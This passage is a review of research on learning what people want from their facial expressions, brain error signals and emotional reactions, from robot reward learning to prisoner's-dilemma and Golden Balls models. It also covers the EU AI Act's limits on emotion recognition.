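In a newer study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) did ask people how they felt. They showed 2,185 short videos to 1,332 people in an English-language survey, mostly in North America and Europe, and to 61 people in Japan. Participants recorded 45,231 reactions on webcams, and many chose from 34 emotion words to describe their response. The researchers trained models to predict the average feeling reported for each video from viewers'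 average facial expression. The correlation between prediction and report was 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Faces carried information about at least 12 distinct kinds of feeling, twice as many as Ekman's list.

Predictions from single reactions were only modestly accurate. One American's reaction to a video captured 14.5 per cent of the variance in the average American expression, and one Japanese person's reaction captured 3.1 per cent. A film studio testing a trailer on a thousand people can average their reactions, but a household robot has only one person to observe. The researchers had also told participants to use their faces expressively, after some people in the pilot study said they had held back. This probably made their faces easier to read than those of people given no such instruction.

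In another large study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate expressions from photographs and rate their meaning. Using a neural network, they found 28 distinct dimensions in these ratings. This supports using more than six emotion words to describe faces, but the ratings measure what people think an expression means, and they can be wrong about what the person feels even when they agree.

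A person's face gives some evidence of what they feel, but the evidence is weak, and its strength depends on the person and the setting. Human observers can partly compensate because they also know the situation, but the classifier in *DQN-TAMER* has only the image. *DQN-TAMER* also fixes the value of each expression in advance. A safer approach is to measure the value of facial movements in the setting where the machine will use them.

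### Learning the reward from facial movements

Cui and colleagues used a system called EMPATHIC to learn tasks from reactions that people produce anyway, such as a scowl at a robot vacuum. First, people watch a machine do a task whose rewards the researchers already know, and a network learns to connect the people's reactions with those rewards. The network then estimates the rewards for a task from people's reactions alone.

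For the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around an 8-by-8 grid. Picking up a passenger earned $6, hitting a roadblock cost $1 and hitting a parked car cost $5. The observers' pay rose and fell with these earnings. Each person began with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card at the end. The researchers told participants only that they were recording reactions for research purposes. Participants first drove the taxi themselves to understand the task, and they chose a vehicle for each session. The choice changed only how the taxi looked, but the researchers hoped it would make people care more about its success.

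The taxi drove badly by design. It picked one of three plans at random, each treating either passengers, roadblocks or parked cars as the objects with the highest reward, and it sometimes changed plans on the way. The three rewards add up to zero, so a taxi that reaches all three kinds of object equally often gets zero reward on average.

Before training the network, the six researchers tested whether the faces contained usable information. Each watched one recording from every participant, alongside a replay of the game that used colours to hide what the objects were, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing averages 0. The six judges' mean score was 0.21, or about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order. Individual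 means ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, and only the best judge did significantly better than chance after a correction for the number of tests. The faces contained some information about the rewards, but most of the researchers could not make much use of it.

The judges had found seven gestures useful: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. When two of the researchers marked these gestures in the videos, smiles made up a large share of them but had no strong connection with good or bad events. Cui and colleagues observe that this contradicts the assumption in several earlier systems, including the one in *DQN-TAMER*, that a smile always means approval, though they say the finding may be specific to their experiment. Frowns were more useful. They typically followed a bad event by about a second and a half, and nods followed good events in the same way.

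The network's input comes from OpenFace, an existing program that measures head position and the activity of individual facial muscles in each frame of video. The researchers added a calculation of how fast the head moves back and forth, which picks out nods and shakes. The network receives these measurements for a short window that starts at an event and continues after it, because reactions take time. Its output is three probabilities, one for each of the rewards +6, −1 and −5. Training reduces a total error of this form:

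error = error on the reward + 2 × error on its sign + error on the gestures

The second term penalizes the network especially heavily for mistaking a gain for a loss. The third comes from having the network also predict the gestures that the researchers marked, which helps it learn from a small dataset. Because the network never receives the taxi's position or actions, it can be moved to another task, but it can't use the situation to interpret a face.

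To learn what the observer wants, the taxi considers all six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three kinds of object. It starts by treating them as equally likely and updates them with each reaction:

P(ranking | objects, faces) ∝ P(ranking) × the product, over all events, of P(reward that the ranking gives the object | face)

Suppose the taxi runs into a blue object and the network assigns probabilities of 0.5 to +6, 0.2 to −1 and 0.3 to −5. The taxi then assigns a probability of 0.5 to rankings in which blue objects are worth +6. After four more reactions like this one, that probability rises to 0.92, so weak readings of single faces can add up to a firm conclusion. But the calculation treats each reaction as separate evidence, as the host did with the polite guest's smiles. An observer who grins at every crash would make the taxi more confident in the wrong ranking each time.

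### How well EMPATHIC worked

The researchers ran three tests, each on data a little further from what the network had trained on. For the first, they held out one of each observer's three sessions. On these sessions the network ranked the rewards significantly better than random guessing (p = 0.002), and it still did so without the additional exercise on gestures (p = 0.02). It had already trained on other sessions with the same people, so this test does not show that it can read a stranger's face.

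The second test used ten new people, and the taxi now changed its driving in response to their faces as they watched. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a random policy would, and in seven it ended up giving the highest probability to rankings that lead to the best driving. The counts in an appendix are slightly different. Nine sessions ended with positive earnings there, but only eight were significantly above the random policy. According to the appendix, the taxi also became fairly certain in three sessions of rankings that put passengers highest.

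These sessions took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the observers were friends of the researchers and took part in the researchers' homes. They were not paid and did not practise driving the taxi. Cui and colleagues suspect that this made the results worse, which is plausible, since people with nothing at stake have less reason to react. But friends may be more expressive than strangers, which would have improved the results. Ten sessions also leave a lot of uncertainty, since nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

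For the third test, 14 of the original observers watched a real robot arm sort rubbish. The arm earned them $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin, lost them $1 when it put in anything else, and earned them nothing if it put nothing in. Each person saw seven of eight prepared sequences. The researchers took the network they had trained on the taxi task, reduced its output to a score for how positive a reaction looked, and averaged that score over each sequence and over everyone who watched it. The resulting ranking of the eight sequences correlated with the true ranking (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

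That figure is much higher than the judges' 0.21, but it measures something different because it depends on averaging the faces of many observers. The large webcam study shows how much averaging can help. The robot test also used people the network had already seen, though on a new task. The live test used new people but kept the original task, so neither test shows whether the network can interpret a new person's reactions to a new task, which a household robot would have to do from the start.

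All the formal results come from only 17 observers, mostly computer science students between 18 and 28, who watched the machine in an isolated room with nothing else to do. At home, a person may frown at a text message while the robot is working well. The system would then have to find out what the frown was about, but its network has no output for the object of a feeling, so it attributes each reaction to the latest event. Ong and colleagues pointed out that emotion labels lack the same information.

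### What the payments assume

To train the network, the researchers needed a correct label for each face, which they took from the payments. If a passenger is worth $6 to the observer, the observer's reaction to a passenger is an example of how a person looks when something worth +6 happens. This avoids the common view, since nobody has to decide what a smile means. It assumes that the observers wanted money in proportion to the amounts and wanted little else from the taxi. The assumption is wrong for a student who wants the taxi to fail because it navigates badly. It is also wrong for one who finds crashes funny, and the network would then learn from a laugh labeled −5.

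The timing of most gestures was very similar for losses of $1 and $5, so it was hard to distinguish the two losses from a single gesture. When the researchers started the calculation with strong but mistaken beliefs about the ranking, the hardest to correct was one that put passengers first but swapped roadblocks and parked cars. Cui and colleagues thus got something close to two-level valence from their richer set of facial movements. That was enough for the taxi, which only had to identify what to aim for, but it would not be enough for a machine that must choose the less bad of two outcomes.

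The payments also don't reflect what observers expect. An observer may look relieved when the taxi swerves away from a parked car, even though no money changes hands. Another may expect the taxi to reach a passenger, see it hit a roadblock instead, and look as upset over $1 as someone else would over $5. The researchers admit that changing expectations could affect reactions and that their model leaves them out. They tried training networks to predict other quantities, including the long-run value of an action and a measure of surprise, but none did better than always guessing the average. They suspect that learning is hard because the face looks almost the same from one moment to the next while the correct answer changes.

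*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies learning from known rewards for behaviour of all kinds, including clumsy attempts and gestures. Examples with known rewards get around the identifiability problem from the dinner table by showing how people behave when they want a particular thing. The researchers prove that, with enough data, the method reaches the best conclusions the behaviour allows. Their proof requires people to behave the same way during training and in use, whatever the kind of behaviour.

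People's reactions to a robot will often differ from those in its training set. A paid student in a laboratory and a tired parent in a kitchen may react differently to the same mistake. People may also change how they react once they know the machine is learning from their faces. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could fake reactions to manipulate the machine, for example a robot in a hospital corridor. Even a user with no bad intentions may start smiling at the robot to encourage it, which is a different kind of behaviour from the reactions it was trained on.

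### Error signals from the brain

Signals that people can't easily control would avoid some of these problems. When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. It appears without deliberate action, so the polite guest's manners would presumably affect it less than they affect his smile. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles to a goal.

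A neural network estimates the probability p that a stretch of brain activity contains an error signal, and the arm receives 1 − p as reward, combined with rewards from the task. The researchers used an existing dataset of brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot act against their expectations. They tested the network on each person after training it only on the other 11. Its accuracy was 70 to 90 per cent for most people and close to chance for a few.

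They compared the result with two arms that had no brain signals. One received reward only for completing the task and penalties for collisions. The other also received a detailed reward, designed by hand, for staying close to an ideal path. In the last third of training, the success rates were:

| Source of reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Completion and collisions only | 0.00 |
| With brain signals | 0.39 |
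| With a detailed reward designed by hand | 0.54 |

Kim and colleagues describe performance with brain signals as comparable to performance with the hand-built reward. The gap between 0.39 and 0.54 is noticeable, but results varied so much between runs and people (standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.45) that the size of the true difference is hard to estimate.

In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) changed the reward based on brain signals to 0.5 − p, so that a likely error produces a penalty, and varied its weight. Without brain signals, the arm succeeded 22 per cent of the time after a longer training period. The rate rose to 37 per cent at a weight of 0.3 but fell to 14 per cent at 0.5, which was worse than using no signals. The arm with the heaviest weighting also had the fewest collisions. The researchers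 conclude that it had become too cautious, and an arm that attempts little gives an observer few errors to notice. The earlier study had found the best results at a weight of 0.7, so the right weight seems to depend on the system, and a designer would have to find it by trial.

During training, the researchers replayed the old recordings of people watching a different robot do different things, so nobody in either study saw the simulated arm. The experiments can therefore show that a noisy stream of error signals helps an arm learn if the signals match its mistakes, but not that the arm learned what those 12 people prefer, such as how far they like a robot to stay from a bottle.

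Error signals are also ambiguous evidence of preferences. The robot's errors in the recordings were both unexpected and, presumably, unwanted, so a network trained on these examples can't learn to distinguish the two. If the response mainly reflects surprise, a robot could be penalized for finding an unfamiliar but better route, but not for repeating an annoying mistake every day once its owner has come to expect it. Testing this would require recordings of people's responses to pleasant surprises and predictable failures.

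### The European ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools

Doubts about emotion recognition have shaped European Union law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act permits emotion recognition in most other settings but classifies it as high-risk.

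The Act's preamble gives scientific grounds for the ban by stating that expressions of emotion vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It also criticises the systems for limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three standards Barrett and colleagues used in their review. The preamble adds that the imbalance of power at work and in education could lead to unfair treatment. More accurate systems would not remove that concern, because an employer who could read workers' feelings would have even more power over them.

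The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and ways of moving. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 therefore exclude software that infers feelings from written text. They also interpret the exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't defend general monitoring of stress as a health measure. The ban stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track anger in its employees, but not in its customers. The Act does not count pain or fatigue as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover systems that detect when a pilot or driver is getting tired.

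A company that wanted its robots to learn from factory workers' faces would have to take this into account. The system in *DQN-TAMER* labels emotions, so the ban would fairly clearly cover it. EMPATHIC estimates only reward, and its designers might argue that it does not infer emotion. However, the Act lists satisfaction as an example of an emotion, and estimating from a worker's face whether a robot has done well is very close to inferring satisfaction. Leaving out the emotion labels may make such a system more accurate without making it legal. The safety exception would more plausibly cover a robot that slows down when a nearby worker looks frightened.

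## Reading wishes from joy, regret and anger in a game of cooperation

The table in *DQN-TAMER* gives a smile the same reward whatever has just happened. Reverse appraisal combines the expression with the event. Games are a good place to study it because everybody knows what each player did and got. Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of reverse appraisal for the prisoner's dilemma in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*. The model infers one preference, which is how much a player cares about what the other player gets.

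### The game and the players' preferences

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, that player exploits the other and gets 5 points, while the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

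People who care about the other player's points may cooperate anyway. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight someone gives to their own gains and to other people's. Terada and colleagues express it as an angle, θ:

utility = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other player's payoff

At 0°, the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the player is selfish and counts only their own points. At 45°, both are about 0.707, so a prosocial player gives the two payoffs equal weight. At 90°, only the other player's points count, and at negative angles the player wants the other to lose.

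With the payoffs above, a selfish player values exploiting the other at 5 and mutual cooperation at 3. A prosocial player values mutual cooperation at 0.707 × (3 + 3) = 4.24 and exploiting the other at 0.707 × (5 + 0) = 3.54. The prosocial player also values being exploited at 3.54, because the total points are the same. The formula therefore cannot represent someone who dislikes unequal results.

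### From an outcome to an expression

The model also needs a probability for each choice and each expression. It first converts the utilities of the four outcomes into positive shares that add up to one, using a standard formula called the softmax:

share of an outcome = exp(κ × its utility) / sum of exp(κ × utility) over all four outcomes

The number κ sets how sensitive the player is to differences in utility. If κ is high, the best outcome gets almost the entire share, and if it is close to zero, all four outcomes get about the same share. The probability that the player cooperates is the sum of the shares of the two outcomes in which they cooperate.

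For feelings, the model compares each outcome with the player's favourite:

satisfaction = share of the outcome / largest share

dissatisfaction = 1 − satisfaction

These two numbers then serve as the probabilities of expressions. Terada and colleagues follow appraisal theory, in which people feel joy when they reach a goal, regret when they have obstructed their own goal, and anger when somebody else has obstructed it.

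| Outcome | Expressions and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Joy (satisfaction) or regret (dissatisfaction) |
| The player exploits the other | Joy (satisfaction) or regret (dissatisfaction) |
| The other exploits the player | Anger (dissatisfaction) |
| Both defect | Neutral face (dissatisfaction) |

Regret after mutual cooperation may look odd, but a selfish player has just missed a chance to get 5 points instead of 3. An observer who sees a round of the game can now revise their belief about the player's angle with Bayes' rule:

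P(θ | choice, expression, outcome) ∝ P(choice | θ) × P(expression | θ, outcome) × P(θ)

The result then becomes the prior for the next round.

### What a smile means with and without the outcome

An example with κ = 1 shows how much the outcome affects the probability of joy. The example and its payoffs do not come from Terada and colleagues' paper. Dividing by the largest share cancels the sum in the softmax, so satisfaction is exp(utility − highest utility). For a selfish player, mutual cooperation is worth 3 and the best outcome is worth 5, so the probability of joy is exp(−2), or about 0.14. For a prosocial player, mutual cooperation is the best outcome, so the probability of joy is 1.

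| Expression | Probability if prosocial (45°) | Probability if selfish (0°) | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy after mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 0.14 | Prosocial, 7.4 to 1 |
| Joy after exploiting the other | 0.49 | 1.00 | Selfish, 2.0 to 1 |
| Joy after one of these, outcome unknown | 0.75 | 0.57 | Prosocial, 1.3 to 1 |

The third row describes an observer who sees the smile but not the outcome, and it assumes that the two outcomes are equally common for both types of player. If the observer starts out thinking the player is equally likely to be prosocial or selfish, then going by the expression alone, a smile after mutual cooperation raises the probability of "prosocial" to 0.88, and a smile after exploitation lowers it to 0.33. Without the outcome, the probability is 0.57, only slightly above the initial 0.5. If mutual cooperation made up only 37 per cent of the cases, the smile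 would provide no evidence about the player's type.

The ratios also depend on κ. At κ = 2, joy after mutual cooperation favours the prosocial player by 55 to 1, and at κ = 0.5 by only 2.7 to 1. An observer who misjudges κ will be much too confident or much too cautious, as will a host who misjudges how often guests smile out of politeness.

Regret is stronger evidence than joy. In the example, a player at exactly 45° never regrets mutual cooperation, and one at exactly 0° never regrets exploiting anyone, so a single look of regret rules out one of the two types. But regret after mutual cooperation leaves some doubt about the angle. A player at 90°, who cares only about the other's points, would have preferred to lose so that the other could get 5, and is just as likely to show regret as the selfish player. The observer would have to see how the player reacts to exploiting somebody to tell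 the two apart.

The model makes little use of the differences between the emotions it names. After any given outcome, the listed expressions differ only in whether the player is satisfied. Regret and anger differ in who is to blame, but the outcome already shows who is to blame, because the model allows anger only when the other player has defected against a cooperator. In this game, an observer who recorded only the outcome and whether the player was pleased could draw almost the same conclusions.

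### How people interpret the same expressions

Terada and colleagues drew on a series of experiments by de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues. In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (2014), 40 people played 25 rounds against Ethan, a computer-generated character. Ethan always defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. For half the participants, he showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them. For the other half, he showed regret after mutual cooperation and joy after exploiting them. Participants cooperated in 45 per cent of rounds with the first Ethan and in 24 per cent with the second.

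This is hard to explain by emotional contagion, in which people catch the feeling they see, because a smile should then have had much the same effect after either outcome. The participants seem instead to have considered what Ethan was smiling about.

In the second experiment, 926 people imagined a first round with Ethan, watched his reaction on video and rated how likely he was to cooperate next. The table compares their ratings with predictions from the worked example, for an observer who initially thinks the player is equally likely to be prosocial or selfish. Each row without an expression has two ratings because de Melo and colleagues tested joy and regret on separate groups.

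| What Ethan did and showed | Chance of cooperating next, in the worked example | Participants' average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, joy | 72% | 4.93 |
| Cooperated, no expression | 64% | 3.70 and 3.98 |
| Cooperated, regret | 12% | 2.90 |
| Exploited the participant, regret | 73% | 4.63 |
| Exploited the participant, no expression | 27% | 2.91 and 3.21 |
| Exploited the participant, joy | 20% | 2.67 |

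The match is fairly good for a model with invented payoffs and only two types of player. The model also helps explain a result that de Melo and colleagues did not expect. They had predicted that a smile after exploitation would make people expect less cooperation, but the smile had no reliable effect, either in this experiment or in a later one with 1,256 people. One possible explanation they give is that people already assumed an exploiter would be pleased. In the worked example, too, the defection has already made selfishness so likely that the smile lowers expected cooperation by only seven points. The researchers also mention that ratings may have had no room to fall further.

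The match is poorer after mutual cooperation, where a smile influenced participants more than the example predicts and regret influenced them less. People may be reluctant to conclude from one expression that somebody is selfish.

Some participants read Ethan's appraisal as text instead of seeing it on his face. For regret, he wrote "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it". The ratings changed in the same direction and by similar amounts as with the facial expressions, which supports the idea that people infer appraisals from expressions. In further experiments, de Melo and colleagues asked participants how well the outcome suited Ethan and whom he blamed. Joy after mutual cooperation made people more cooperative mainly because they thought he liked the result, while regret after exploitation made them more cooperative because they thought he blamed himself.

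The experiment with 1,256 people paired every outcome with joy, anger, sadness, regret and a neutral face, including pairings that the 2025 model does not allow. When both players had defected, anger and regret affected participants' expectations through their beliefs about whether Ethan blamed himself. Either player could be at fault then, so labeling both emotions "displeased" would have lost information about whether Ethan blamed himself.

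### The test on 711 participants

Terada and colleagues tested their model on data from *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021). In that experiment, 711 people played 20 rounds for points that improved their chances in a $30 lottery. Before starting, each participant learned whether the other player's reputation was good, bad or unknown. The other player then followed either a generous strategy, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection only mildly, or an extortionate one, which often exploits the participant and cooperates just enough to keep them cooperating. Its face showed the cooperative pattern of expressions, the competitive pattern or no emotion.

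The model started each game from the participant's first rating of the other player's reputation. The lowest rating put the centre of the prior at 0° and the highest at 45°. The model updated its estimate after every round. One participant began with the lowest rating and met a generous player with cooperative expressions. Two rounds of mutual cooperation, in which the other player showed joy, moved the estimate towards "prosocial". In the third round, the participant exploited the other player, whose anger moved the estimate partly back. In the fourth, the other player exploited the participant and showed regret, which restored the estimate. After 20 rounds, the estimate was 41° and the predicted chance of cooperation was 69 per cent.

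Across all participants, the model's angles correlated moderately with the final reputation ratings (0.36), as did its predicted chances of cooperation with what participants expected in the last round (0.42). These correlations account for about 13 and 18 per cent of the variation. The model gives everyone the same weights, but Terada and colleagues point out that some people may pay more attention to actions than to faces, or ignore the initial reputation. They derived the probabilities of the expressions from theory and did not check them against what players feel.

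It is also unclear how much of the correlation comes from the faces. In the 2021 analysis, the other player's strategy affected final reputation about ten times as much as its expressions did (effect sizes of 0.185 and 0.018). A model that used only choices might therefore have done nearly as well, but Terada and colleagues do not report that comparison. *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making* (Gratch and de Melo, 2019) describes an earlier Bayesian model that predicted cooperation better than versions without appraisals or expressions, so faces probably add something.

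The expressions did matter in combination with particular strategies and reputations. Extortionate players who started with a good reputation kept it if they showed cooperative expressions. Players with a bad reputation needed both generous play and matching expressions to restore it.

Every "other player" in the 2021 experiment was a computer script with preset faces. The scripts had no social value orientation, so the study can show only whether the model forms the same impressions as people do. Gratch and de Melo, like Ong and colleagues, point out that people's theory of emotion may not match how emotions arise.

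Gratch and de Melo cite, as evidence about real faces, an experiment by Stratou and colleagues in which pairs of people played the game over a video link without speaking. Software tracked the players' expressions, and a player's smiles predicted cooperative choices. Opponents seemed to notice, but they were more likely to defect against someone whose face signalled cooperation.

### Inferring wishes and expectations together

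In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know the rules and the payoffs, so an observer has to infer only what a player wants. Outside the laboratory, people's beliefs are often unknown too. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments to test whether observers can infer both at once.

In the first two, a woman called Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her colleague John often flies. She wants him either to live or to die, and she believes he was either on that plane or on a safe one. Then she learns what happened to him. The researchers gave her a pleased face if she wanted that outcome and a displeased one if she did not, and blended in surprise if the outcome contradicted her belief. Observers saw the outcome and the face and rated the four possible combinations of belief and desire.

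Observers who saw only Grace's reaction to John's fate correctly inferred her desire in all eight versions of the story but her belief in only two. Observers who also saw her expression beforehand, when she knew about the crash but not about John, correctly inferred both in all eight. If her face changed from pleased to displeased, or the reverse, they concluded that she had been wrong about which plane he was on.

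Observers in the first experiment could have used her surprise in the same way, but they largely ignored it, even though a separate group could see surprise in the same faces. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the surprise as intensifying the pleasure or displeasure. Two readings of valence, one before the outcome and one after, were therefore more useful for inferring a belief than one reading with an extra emotion label. EMPATHIC's window starts only when the event happens, so the system misses the earlier reaction.

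The third and fourth experiments used the story of the white powder in the coffee, but now Grace put the powder there herself. When her belief and desire explained her action, observers correctly inferred both from a single reaction. They had much more trouble when Grace wanted John to live, thought the powder was poison and put it in his coffee anyway. If John lived and she looked happy and surprised, observers correctly concluded that she wanted him alive, but wrongly concluded that she had thought the powder was sugar. Seeing her earlier reaction as well corrected this kind of mistake in only one of four versions.

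In all four experiments, people generally found desires easier to recover than beliefs, although in one version of the last their ratings did not clearly separate the possibilities. They made mistakes about beliefs because they assumed that others act to get what they want, and inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption. Wu and colleagues name coercion, addiction and compulsion as cases where it fails. In such cases, a person's distress may be the best evidence that the action does not reflect their wishes, but a machine that gave the action more weight than the facial expression would explain the distress away.

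Wu and colleagues' Bayesian model matched the observers' ratings with correlations of 0.95 or more in the main experiments. Without the expressions, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.53. A rival model learned direct associations between features of the event and mental states, but had only 33 cases to learn from. Its median correlation on new cases was 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model. As in the games, the correct answer was the mental state that the researchers had used to design the face.

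People can infer beliefs better in other settings. *People Form and Use Inferences Based Purely on Others' Simple Affective Responses* (Dashti, Hare and Vollberg, 2026) reports four studies in which people judged from affective reactions alone whether someone had high or low expectations, and noticed when those expectations changed. These judgments also influenced how people treated others in games about dividing money. This is consistent with the findings about Grace, because an observer who can assume that somebody wants more money can infer fairly directly from a disappointed look at $100 that they expected more. When the desire is unknown too, the look could be explained by either what the person expected or what they wanted.

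### Separating liking a thing from caring about a person

A similar ambiguity arises between material preferences (which resources an agent values) and social preferences (how it weighs its own share against another player's). In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide something, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *Disentangling Social and Material Preferences from Emotional Expressions* (2026) describes a version with several kinds of resource to divide. The 323 participants saw how strongly an agent reacted to different divisions, then estimated both kinds of preference.

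Suppose an agent smiles at a division that gives it the oranges and the other player the apples. It may love oranges, or it may be pleased that the other player got the apples. To separate the two explanations, an observer needs to see how the agent reacts when one player's share changes and the other's stays the same. Seeing more reactions will not help if both shares always change together.

Participants judged material preferences more accurately when the reactions better distinguished the possibilities. Their estimates of social preferences only weakly matched the predictions of a Bayesian model and clustered near the middle of the scale. People may have strong prior beliefs that most others are moderately fair, or the scale may have encouraged middling answers. The study does not rule out either explanation.

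This makes the correlations for the 711 participants seem less surprising. Terada and colleagues' model only has to infer the angle, because it assumes that players value points and nothing else. Someone who enjoys winning for its own sake, or who is bored and wants the game to end, would show joy and regret that the model cannot explain correctly, and it would attribute these emotions to generosity or selfishness. A designer who uses reverse appraisal to learn what a user wants has a harder problem, because both what the user values and their concern for others are unknown.

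### Feigned emotion

Players can also show feelings they do not have, and the formulas of Terada and colleagues contain no term for this, so the model is easy to deceive. In the worked example, a selfish player never regrets exploiting anyone, so one convincing look of regret would make the observer infer that the player is prosocial. In the simulations on the 2021 data, extortionate players with cooperative expressions also appeared more prosocial than their strategy warranted.

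People are sometimes more suspicious. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, De Melo and Terada (2020) had 321 people play against generous or extortionate scripts, which the participants believed were other people. Cooperative expressions made participants more cooperative towards generous players but had no detectable effect with extortionate ones. Participants also rated the emotions of generous players as more genuine (4.94 compared with 3.98 on a scale from 1 to 7), but only when the expressions were cooperative. The evidence that the expressions worked differently with the two strategies is mixed, because the conventional statistical test fell just short of significance (p = 0.068).

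Players have good reasons to fake or hide emotions. De Melo and colleagues (2014) cite research in which negotiators tended to concede to an angry opponent because they inferred from the anger that the opponent had ambitious goals. A satisfied opponent can therefore gain by looking angry, though Gratch and de Melo note that this can backfire. In Stratou and colleagues' experiment, opponents took advantage of friendly players, who therefore had a reason to hide their smiles.

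Designers can make an artificial agent produce any expression they want, whether or not it reflects a wish. According to *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), people who see an AI's emotional reactions before a negotiation can infer its hidden preferences and reach agreements that suit both sides better. They can do so only if the reactions follow from the preferences. *EmoDistill* (2026) describes training language-model agents to use emotion as a tactic in negotiations with one another. Reverse appraisal of such an agent would recover whatever the tactic was meant to suggest. *EmoDistill* warns against using the method to manipulate people.

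The same difficulty arises when machines try to interpret people. In the 2014 paper, de Melo and colleagues advise that a machine whose action makes someone smile should use context to work out the mental state behind the smile, not just treat it as a reward. This is better than a fixed table of rewards, but users can still fake their reactions, as Cui and colleagues warned. Someone who knows that a machine will divide a task according to how upset people look may well act more upset than they are.

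A designer can include feigned emotion in the likelihood model. Suppose, in the worked example, that a selfish player fakes regret after 30 per cent of exploitations. The look of regret then favours "prosocial" by only 1.7 to 1, while the defection favours "selfish" by about 3.3 to 1. Together they favour "selfish" by 1.9 to 1, and after five such rounds by 26 to 1. The original formulas would have ruled out "selfish" after the first round. But the correction depends on the 30 per cent figure, which the observer cannot estimate from faces alone. Estimating it requires evidence that is hard to fake, such as whether the player who looks sorry stops defecting.

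## Predicting feelings in a television game of trust

Terada and colleagues hand-wrote the rule linking a player's wishes to feelings, and it covers only a few expressions and one preference. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) built a much richer rule for 20 emotions and fitted it to ordinary people's predictions. Their model runs forwards, from an event to the feelings it should cause.

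In the final of the British gameshow *Golden Balls*, two contestants who have built up a jackpot each secretly choose to "Split" or "Steal". If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk in front of the studio audience, and usually both promise to split. The game is close to a prisoner's dilemma, except that a player whose opponent steals gets nothing either way. Splitting therefore never earns a player more than stealing, yet contestants split about half the time.

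### What one choice reveals

The model assumes that players care about more than money. It borrows two further motives from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed that people dislike ending up behind others and, to a varying degree, dislike ending up ahead of them:

value of money = w_money × v(winnings − winnings expected before the game)

value of being ahead = −w_ahead × v(how much more the player got)

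value of being behind = −w_behind × v(how much less the player got)

Each weight w lies between 0 and 1. The function v takes the logarithm of one plus the amount and keeps the amount's sign, so each extra dollar counts for less than the one before.

Because the game is on television, the model adds three terms for reputation:

value of reputation = −r_money × v(pot × apparent w_money) + r_ahead × v(pot × apparent w_ahead) + r_behind × v(pot × apparent w_behind)

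An "apparent" weight is the weight a viewer would infer from the player's choice. The simulated player therefore imagines an observer trying to work out the player's motives. A player may split to look generous, or steal to look hard to exploit.

Players also have a belief about how likely the opponent is to split. As in the model of Terada and colleagues, a softmax turns the expected value of each choice into the probability that a player makes it. Bayes' rule is then used to infer the weights and the belief from the choice.

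In a hypothetical game with a $10,000 jackpot, a player had expected to win $1,000 and places a weight of 1 on money and 0.2 each on being ahead and being behind. Leaving reputation aside, this player splits with probability 0.31 if they think the opponent is 50 per cent likely to split, and 0.71 if they think the opponent is 80 per cent likely to. Seeing the player split is therefore evidence of what they expected the opponent to do as well as what they wanted, and an observer who initially considered both beliefs equally plausible should raise the probability of the more trusting one from 0.5 to 0.70.

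Human observers drew conclusions similar to the model's. They judged that a player who split cared less about money than one who stole, was more bothered by being ahead, and was less bothered by being behind.

### From motives to envy

Once the opponent's choice is known, the model computes how the player would appraise the result. For money, being ahead and being behind, it asks four things:

- how good the outcome was in that respect (achieved utility)
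- how it compared with what the player expected (prediction error)
- how much better or worse it would have been if the opponent had chosen differently
- how much better or worse it would have been if the player had chosen differently

That makes 12 appraisals. The three reputation terms add only two each, because a player's reputation depends on their own choice and the opponent can't change it. The last appraisal measures how unexpected the opponent's choice was, which brings the total to 19.

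Suppose that the player in the example splits and the opponent steals. Two of the appraisals matter most for envy. The table applies the researchers' formulas to three invented players:

| Belief that the opponent would split | Weight on being behind | Prediction error about being behind | Gain if the opponent had split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | −1.7 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 0.4 | −4.3 | 4.0 |

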